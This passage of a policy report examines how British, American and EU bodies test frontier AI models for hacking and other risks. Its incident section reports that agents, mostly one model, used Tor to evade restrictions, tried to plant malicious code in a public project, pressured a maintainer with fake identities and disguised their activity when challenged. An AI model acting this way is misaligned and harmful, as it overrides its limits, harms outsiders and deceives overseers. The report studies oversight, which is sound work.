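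Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Since a complete attack counts as 32 steps, the seven failed attempts averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of the improvement in the average therefore came from the three successful attempts.

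Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, though even one success shows that the model can complete the attack.

Anthropic then gave the institute a newer version of the same model, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. On this test alone, the improvement could be luck. If the two versions' nine successes had fallen at random among their twenty attempts, the newer version would have had six or more of them about 18% of the time. But it also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that network before. A company can evidently make a model much better at hacking without renaming it, so an evaluation applies only to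 the version the evaluator received.

The institute had access to the earlier version before its release. It did not mention access to the model's weights in either report, but it has since said that switching off companies' cyber filters, which block dangerous requests, is standard in its cyber tests.

The AI Security Institute warned that The Last Ones was easier to attack than many real networks. It had no defenders, lacked common security tools, and did not penalize Mythos Preview for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside. It cautioned that the model's failure in April on Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, did not show whether the model could attack such equipment, because it had got stuck on the ordinary computing parts. The test may also have understated the model's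 abilities, because its performance was still improving near the token limit.

According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, sceptics have pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 does about as well as Mythos Preview on many hacking tests and that its launch did not cause a catastrophe. The institute's results partly support them, since GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier version of Mythos Preview. But the absence of a catastrophe after a launch is only weak evidence that a model is harmless.

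The AI Security Institute also tracks progress with a collection of shorter hacking tasks. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens on these tasks so that it can compare new models with old ones, although it knows that the limit understates what they can do. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a time horizon for them. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. In February the institute had shortened its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from eight months to 4.7, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded the new trend.

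### What the institute publishes and what companies decide

The institute chooses the questions, runs the tests and judges the results. Companies control access and alone decide whether to change a model or hold it back. Rost gives the institute a "failing" grade for its ability to correct AI systems because it cannot require changes or block a release it considers unsafe.

The institute publishes many of its results, along with Inspect, testing software that anyone can use. Some of its work relies on sensitive information about how to cause harm, which it has good reason to keep secret. The public also does not always know which models the institute is testing. Rost points out that no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public if a company refuses access.

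It is less clear who can delay or edit the institute's findings. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's approval, but the institute did not state in either of its Mythos Preview reports whether they needed Anthropic's. A public body could easily disclose this.

The institute also did not identify any change that Anthropic made to the model or its release because of the results. Anthropic already considered the model dangerous enough to announce it alongside a programme worth over $100 million to secure important software. Companies may well strengthen their safeguards after private feedback from the institute, but outsiders cannot credit the institute with changes they don't know about.

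### When the institute's own test went wrong

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. During a hacking exercise, an AI agent (a model that takes actions over many steps) was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Staff shut down the tests within an hour of the alert, and the institute disclosed the incident in August.

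The AI Security Institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

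Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, but the nine cases were not independent. One agent had left messages and accounts on GitHub for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them. The nine runs therefore cannot be used to estimate how often an agent would go out of bounds without such help. The institute is also unsure when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

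Several of the institute's own decisions contributed. It had switched off the companies' cyber filters and given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, and a mistake in some prompts made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules. Nobody was watching the runs as they happened. The institute admitted it had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough. It promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and better checks that its tasks are solvable.

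The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the agents had nearly succeeded and only human vigilance had stopped them. It described the incident as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". It deserves credit for publishing a detailed and embarrassing account. But it had not designed the exercise to look for this behaviour, and a general security alarm caught it.

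The institute investigated the incident and said it intended to have METR review it independently, though the two were still discussing the review's scope. METR has the technical skill, but the institute chose it, and METR depends on Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their models. Parliamentary committees can question the institute's leaders, but MPs have neither the time nor the expertise to work through the records of 122 runs. A standing investigator that neither the institute nor the companies could choose would be more credible, which matters more now that a failed test can affect people who never agreed to take part.

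### Joint tests with other governments

The institute also runs tests with an international network of government institutes. Adan and colleagues used the published records of the network's three joint exercises, held between November 2024 and July 2025, to work out what each of the ten members did. Every member that led an exercise also ran models in it. In the table, "contributed" means other work, such as translating or writing tasks, with no recorded model runs.

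| Member | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom | Led | Led | Led |
| United States | Led | Contributed | Did not take part |
| Japan | Role not recorded | Led | Contributed |
| Australia | Role not recorded | Ran models | Ran models |
| France, South Korea and the EU AI Office | Role not recorded | Contributed | Ran models |
| Canada and Kenya | Role not recorded | Contributed | Contributed |

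In the first exercise, the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on three benchmarks. In the second, Singapore led tests in ten languages and the United Kingdom led tests on cybersecurity. The two countries divided the third in a similar way, with Singapore leading on data leaks and fraud. The EU AI Office ran tests in the third exercise but did not design any, so a public body can run tests without controlling the questions.

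Company goodwill explains little of this pattern. Llama 3.1 and the two models in the language tests are open-weight, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run them. The lead institutes had the testing platform and scoring tools and led the analysis, so other governments depended on Britain and Singapore in these exercises, much as Britain depends on companies for access to unreleased models.

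In the second exercise, the automated marking disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. In the third, the disagreement ranged from 15% to 41%, depending on which model did the marking. Adan and colleagues suggest that the marking worked worst in the languages of members with the least control, but Japanese is an exception in their own data. It had the highest disagreement in the second exercise, at 18.9%, even though Japan had co-led the language tests.

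Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the exercise, including its scoring. By October 2026 they had found no published joint exercise after the third. Rost writes that the United States' withdrawal from joint testing has made the network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal". Britain has also made separate arrangements, including a May 2026 agreement with Australia's institute to share research findings.

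### Dependence on companies and on Washington

Some people conclude from the institute's voluntary access that companies must trust it, since they hand over unreleased models and let it switch off their filters. Others argue that the risk of losing access gives the institute a reason to avoid awkward questions, soften a report or publish it after the release, when it matters less.

There is little sign that the institute has gone easy on Anthropic. It reported that one of the company's models could carry out a complete network attack, and that another was the source of nearly all the unauthorised actions in July. The first finding is weak evidence of independence, because Anthropic was itself telling people how dangerous the model was. The second was presumably less welcome to the company. Stronger evidence would be a report, before a release, that a model was more dangerous or its safeguards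 weaker than the company claimed. Even many critical reports, though, would not show which questions the institute had decided not to investigate.

In September 2026, news reports claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. According to The Indian Express, the institute wrote in a September letter that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked access for all testers outside the US. British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

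On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the government, the testing followed work with the developers and the US government. Narayan said Britain's relationship with the US was built on trust, but conceded that a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

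If the reports are right, the institute's good relations with companies did not protect its access, and being more timid would not have protected it either. A British law might not have solved the problem, because an American company facing contradictory demands from two governments could delay its British launch and keep the model in the United States.

### Plans for a law

*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. In his October speech, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government is considering amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before the House of Lords, to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable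 and no obligation on AI developers (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*). She added that incident reporting rules might apply only to the victims of an attack, such as a company running an essential service, and not to the firm that built the AI.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to get access to models. It calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator separate from the institute. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could require independent verification of a company's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban a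 release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control.

Under this plan the institute would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, and the regulator would enforce their limits. This division seems sensible because researchers can test whether a model can take over a network, but how much danger the public should tolerate is a political question that ministers have to answer for in Parliament. With a separate regulator, the researchers who ask a company for help would also not be the officials who punish it. Companies might still become less open with the institute once they knew that the regulator would use its findings, which is a reason to give the institute a legal right of access as well.

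The committee has eleven members from three parties, but it can only make recommendations. The government would have to decide whether to introduce the bill.

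## The United States: a small civilian centre and classified testing

The US government's civilian testing centre has about an eighth of the British institute's budget, although most of the models the British institute tests come from American companies. The centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards for industry. In June 2026 President Trump ordered national security agencies to set up a separate, classified way of testing how well AI models can hack.

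### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

President Biden's administration founded the centre in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In April 2024 it chose Paul Christiano, who had once run a team at OpenAI, to lead testing of the most advanced models. Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024) reported that NIST was already short of money and was asking Congress for $65 million to carry out important parts of Biden's executive order on AI. Under its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, the institute persuaded OpenAI and Anthropic to let it test models before release. CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role* reported her departure in February 2025, soon after Trump revoked Biden's order.

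The institute nearly lost its staff at about the same time. A government memo suggested that agencies consider firing employees on probation, a group that included most recent hires and almost everyone at the institute, but the threat passed. *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued for keeping the institute and giving it more money. It argued that the government needs to know whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, and that closing the institute and rebuilding the same ability elsewhere would be wasteful. It also saw the institute's lack of regulatory power as an advantage.

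In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI continued to make voluntary testing agreements with companies. Its new duties included comparing American with foreign AI and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, objected that a body meant to work with academics and civil society had become the industry's main contact in government. An evaluator that also lobbies for the firms it evaluates has a conflict of interest, even if different employees do the two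 jobs.

In autumn 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA hurrying to obey the same order. The centre's mandate on NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is otherwise much the same as in 2025. CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It relies on voluntary agreements and cannot demand a model or stop a release. It may have some influence through government purchasing, because it agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI that federal agencies might buy.

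### How CAISI measured the Chinese lag

CAISI's best-known public work compares Chinese models with American ones. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so CAISI could download them and run them on rented servers. It therefore held all five powers, from choosing the questions to publishing the results, and needed no company's permission.

In its first comparison, in September 2025, CAISI tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When CAISI used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

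By May 2026 CAISI was measuring the lag in months. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's new V4 Pro model was about eight months behind the best American models. To do this, it used a method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

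1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a higher chance on easier tasks. CAISI found the model abilities and task difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It then converted ability into points, so that a model with 400 more points has about ten times the odds of solving a given task.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. These scores imply that DeepSeek V4 succeeds about 7% of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time. The closest American match for DeepSeek V4 was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

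DeepSeek's own figures suggested a lag of only two months, because they put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Some of CAISI's results explain the disagreement:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (translating programs) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
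| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

On six of CAISI's nine current benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 scored within five percentage points of Opus 4.6 or ahead of it. It was 14 to 17 points behind on the other three, PortBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek had not reported results on any of those three, and CAISI and the ARC Prize Foundation keep the PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 questions private. The gap may be wider there because DeepSeek trained V4, deliberately or not, on material resembling the public tests, or because V4 is weaker at long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles. The mathematics tests could not show a large gap because every model in the comparison scored at least 90% on them.

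CAISI sensibly chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. But it estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from only part of the test. It also weighted five subjects equally, and only one of the nine benchmarks, ARC-AGI-2, covered abstract reasoning, so a single set of puzzles had a large influence on the overall estimate.

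Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined a model that another Chinese company had released in June. GLM-5.2 matched the six-month-older GPT-5.2 overall and the four-month-older Opus 4.6 in hacking. The drop in the estimated overall gap from eight months to six does not by itself show that China was catching up, because CAISI left ARC-AGI-2 out of the July comparison, so the two estimates cover different subjects as well as different models.

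### Why other estimates differ

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the same two Chinese models on hacking alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), using 70 short tasks and The Last Ones, the simulated company network. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, but on the network it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 was five months behind the frontier on the short tasks and further behind on the network. The institute had found gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025.

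Using its Capabilities Index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In a separate analysis in May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had been only four months behind the best closed ones since January.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own figures, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4, on tests DeepSeek selected | About 2 months |
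| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4, five subjects | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, four subjects | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

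These estimates measure different things. Some compare two countries, while others compare open-weight with closed models, and not all open-weight models are Chinese. The lag can also vary by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the open-weight lag at four months on the index but about seven on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

The choice between public and private tests also matters. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. An adjustment of that size would bring Epoch AI's estimate of four months close to CAISI's eight. According to the analysis, tests can also overstate the gap, because people often test open models through outside hosting companies, and a host that runs a model badly makes it look weaker than it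 is. CAISI avoided this problem by running the models itself.

Two analysts with identical scores can calculate different lags, because companies release models at irregular intervals. Suppose the best American model scored 140 in January, a new one scored 150 in July, and a Chinese model scores 145 in December. The lag is 11 months if measured from the weaker American model and five if measured from the stronger one. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 145 in April, which gives a lag of eight months. The blogger scaling01 describes these three methods in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers the line. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) counts from the first closed model that scored at least as high, which tends to give a short lag. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind by that method and on a different index, compared with CAISI's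 estimate of six.

### Were CAISI's comparisons political?

It is reasonable to suspect political framing. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced the September 2025 results, quotes Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". As well as testing models on software and hacking, the evaluation counted how often they repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. In his AI plan, the president had told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. The public therefore got a detailed account of how Chinese models fail, with American models used mainly for comparison.

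The measurements themselves are better supported. The American and British institutes used different hacking tasks and both found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. The institutes are not entirely independent of each other, since they have worked together and CAISI uses the British institute's testing software, but the British institute had no obvious reason to exaggerate an American lead. CAISI also published results that favoured the Chinese models. It found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and none of the publicly known attacks it tried got GLM-5.2 to work for an attacker.

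Lutnick's framing can still mislead people who read only his statement. A lag of eight months, or four in hacking, is too short to justify much complacency. The British institute concluded from a similar gap that defenders have little time before anyone can download today's best hacking abilities without the safeguards. Budget offices face a similar problem when ministers quote their forecasts selectively. The best protection is for the evaluator to publish its methods and results separately from the minister's remarks. CAISI did that, so outsiders can see that its figures are more modest than Lutnick's claims.

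### A chemistry test built with Scale AI

CAISSI has also shared question writing with others. In autumn 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from the research agreement it had announced with the centre in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and synthesising substances. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

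Earlier chemistry tests mostly used openly harmful requests. DualChem instead uses realistic questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, because the same process can make a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically got about 50% of the questions right, and the best got about 67%.

The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. That alone is not necessarily a fault, since a model that refused every such question would be useless to chemists. It is more worrying that the models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although Scale's researchers had expected them to. Scale also wanted to learn how much a novice could gain from a model. Accuracy is only a rough guide to this, and a better test would compare novices working with and without a model.

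When Scale asked which national security subject to start with, the government chose chemistry. Scale supplied people who could build a large test, while the centre understood the dangers and could bring experts together. Scale then ran the models and published the results. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, says the government should interpret such results and make the policy decisions. This arrangement seems a good use of a small public budget, but Scale also sells testing to private companies, so the government needs enough experts of its own to notice if a test is too easy on a customer. Outsiders cannot easily check for this, because Scale keeps the questions private so that companies cannot train their models on them.

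### The missing reports and the line to the White House

The centre may have few experts left to do that checking. It gets $10 million a year, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026). Timing people on 100 week-long tasks would cost about an eighth of that. In April 2026 the centre's new director lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since.

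The public evaluations also stopped. In August members of Congress began asking why, and in late November the July assessment of GLM-5.2 was still the most recent one on the centre's website. CAISSI has issued guidance for companies on how to prepare for accidents during AI training and testing, but the public cannot learn from it what a new model can do.

The government has not publicly explained the gap. Departures and the lack of a permanent director could account for much of it, and so could a decision to keep results secret. Such a decision would be more serious, because CAISI produced its reports on Chinese models without needing company secrets and had already shown through them that it could publish useful results without revealing its private questions.

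Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently become involved as well, and that one of its offices had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. They spoke anonymously to protect current employees, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Supporters think closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, since few officials have reason to notice a tiny office inside NIST, and even OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support.

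Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings to please technology companies. The two officials did not describe any altered finding. The reports stopped before August, so the more recent reporting arrangement probably did not cause the halt. The centre also never had much legal protection from the president. But an informal arrangement leaves no record of who asked for a change, and an agency without a permanent director would find it harder to refuse one. If the White House wants to hear from the centre more often, it could put the arrangement in writing and promise that the centre's scientists will decide what goes into their reports.

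The president has put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that the administration increasingly treats model safety as a security matter that calls for secrecy. He thinks this leaves too little attention for consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

### Executive Order 14409

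The clearest example of this turn towards secrecy is the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how its system of testing is supposed to work:

1. A small group of national security agencies builds a classified benchmark for advanced hacking ability.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, helps to set the threshold and decides which models meet it. The order calls these "covered frontier models".
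3. The government asks companies that have joined the scheme to provide each covered model for up to 30 days.
4. The company then gives early access to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure, before a wider release.

Thirty days would be much longer than the few days outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and should be enough for thorough testing. But companies can decline to take part, and the order says it does not authorise compulsory licences or permits for new models.

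National security agencies therefore choose the questions, run the tests and judge the results, while companies control access and decide whether to release the model. The public sees very little. The questions are classified for good reasons, since publishing them could help attackers and let companies train for the test. Those reasons apply less to the rules, such as who reviews a disputed result or how a firm becomes a trusted partner. The order sets no criteria for trusted partners, although early access to a leading model could be valuable to a company.

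The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects most strongly to the NSA director's double role in setting the standard and applying it. If the threshold is badly drawn, outside experts cannot catch the error. Griffin and Tang had the data they needed to discover that a credit rating agency had departed from its own model, but nobody could do a similar study of a classified benchmark without the government's help. The NSA also has its own interest in software flaws, which it can use for spying, so outside checks matter even if its director acts in good faith.

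*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had finished the framework for these tests by its early August deadline. On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not released it. On 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists wrote that trusted partners still had no public criteria to meet.

### Outside assessors or compulsory reviews

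The Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping the system classified but adding an outside assessor. The Defense Department would choose the assessor from its federally funded research centres, which are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The chosen centre's specialists would assess the models, and federal officials with security clearances would make the final decision. NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

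These laboratories already have secure buildings and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts limit outside work, so they avoid the "auditee pays" problem of depending on money from the companies whose models they would test. But they depend on government contracts, and some already work with the agencies that run the benchmark. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors. A laboratory might hesitate to tell the NSA that its threshold is wrong, even if it were willing to tell OpenAI that its model is dangerous. Long contracts and a right to report disagreements to Congress would help.

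Unlike either change, the American AI Security Act would oblige companies to hand over models. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to certain powerful models before releasing them, along with information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30.

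A company could generally release its model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. The same rules would apply after a substantial change to a model. This is useful because a model can become much better at hacking without a change of name, as Mythos Preview did.

The bill also lets a company release its model if the government misses its review deadline. This rule stops an understaffed agency from holding up a product for months without finding anything wrong with it. But it also means that the least tested models could reach the public when the NSA is busiest, and that a future government could weaken the law by underfunding the reviewers. Congress could reduce this risk by guaranteeing funding for reviews, perhaps through a fee that companies pay whatever the result.

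Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asks what government testing is for if officials also encourage companies to test their own models or hire outsiders. The question is fair, since the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September relies on internal controls and outside auditors. Gottheimer answers that private testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He is probably right about tests that require secret knowledge of weapons and foreign hacking. For most other abilities, METR and similar groups have shown that private evaluators can do difficult tests well, but they lack a right of access.

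The bill would give that right only to the NSA. The Commerce Department would write the regulations with the NSA and the Defense Department. This would separate the two roles a little more than the executive order does, but the NSA would still help write the rules, run the tests and recommend changes that companies would generally have to make. CAISI's comparisons earned some trust because outsiders could check them against British and private results. If Congress makes the NSA's reviews compulsory, it could have CAISI publish an unclassified summary of each one. The bill has gone to two House committees and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

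## The European Union: a regulator with legal power to evaluate models

The European Union already has the kind of law that Gottheimer and Lawler want for the United States. Under the AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission (the EU's executive) can demand access to an AI model, test it and order its withdrawal from the European market. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026 and exercises them through its AI Office.

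The powers apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into their products. The most advanced, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, could cause harm on a large scale, so their developers must also test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes a hybrid system in which the Commission shares enforcement with the member states. National authorities supervise most products that contain AI, while the AI Office supervises the general-purpose models.

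### From a request for documents to a fine

The Act gives the Commission a series of increasingly severe powers:

1. Requesting information. The European Commission's text of *Article 91* lets it ask a company for the records the Act requires and for anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines.
2. Evaluating a model. Under *Article 92* in the European Commission's text, the AI Office must first consult a board of member states' representatives. It can then evaluate a model if the company's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk to the EU. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing.
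3. Demanding access. For an evaluation, the Commission can request access through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model) or by other means, including the source code. It must give reasons and a deadline.
4. Ordering changes. *Article 93* in the European Commission's text lets the Commission tell a company to meet its basic duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern".
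5. Imposing a fine. *Article 101* in the European Commission's text sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company must have acted intentionally or negligently, and refusing access to a model is itself an offence.

For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. The €15 million figure is the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

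The AI Office may hold talks with the company before requesting information, access or changes, but it doesn't have to. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the Commission temporarily keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the law. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

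The regulation also allows much deeper access than outside evaluators usually get. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, the computers that host it and any access the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging, so that the company cannot see the test questions and train its next model on them.

### What companies test themselves

The AI Office relies mostly on companies to evaluate their own models and does not routinely test every one. Companies follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the EU published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted the Code, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the work on its safety chapter. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), and the European Commission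 says most of the relevant developers have signed. The Code is voluntary, but a company that has not signed must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

Companies that follow the safety chapter evaluate their models and report on the risks to the AI Office. They must also have qualified independent outsiders assess each model for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) gives two exceptions:

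- The company has already shown that the model is comparably safe.
- The company cannot find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts.

For the first exception, the company must compare its model with one that already complies with the Code. The comparison rests partly on benchmark scores, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its reliability therefore depends on how well the company elicits the models' capabilities, because a company that tests its new model half-heartedly may find it no more dangerous than the old one.

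When outsiders test a model, the Code requires the company to give them adequate access, which can include the model's activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. This goes beyond the black-box access that Casper and colleagues considered insufficient.

The second exception depends on who counts as a suitable evaluator. In July 2026 the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a draft system for scoring evaluators on their skills and their financial, managerial and operational independence from the company. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, reports positive feedback along with some concerns. A strict standard would exclude weak or dependent evaluators, but it would also make it easier for a company to say it could not find anyone suitable.

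Scoring evaluators will not be enough if companies can still choose the most lenient of those who pass. Gujarat certified its pollution auditors, but they still reported false readings while the plants chose and paid them. The AI Office could address this by using its own evaluations as backchecks, repeating some of the tests that a company or its evaluator had reported. The Act does not explicitly provide for random checks, but the power to investigate systemic risks seems broad enough to allow them for the most advanced models.

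The division of the five powers therefore depends on whether the AI Office opens a formal evaluation:

| Power | Usual arrangement under the Code | Formal evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the questions | The company and its outside evaluators | The AI Office |
| Controlling access | The company | The Commission |
| Running the tests | The company and its outside evaluators | The AI Office or experts the Commission appoints |
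| Judging the results | The company first, then the AI Office | The AI Office and the Commission |
| Publishing or acting | The company, unless the Commission intervenes | The Commission, subject to the Court |

### Where the AI Office gets its expertise

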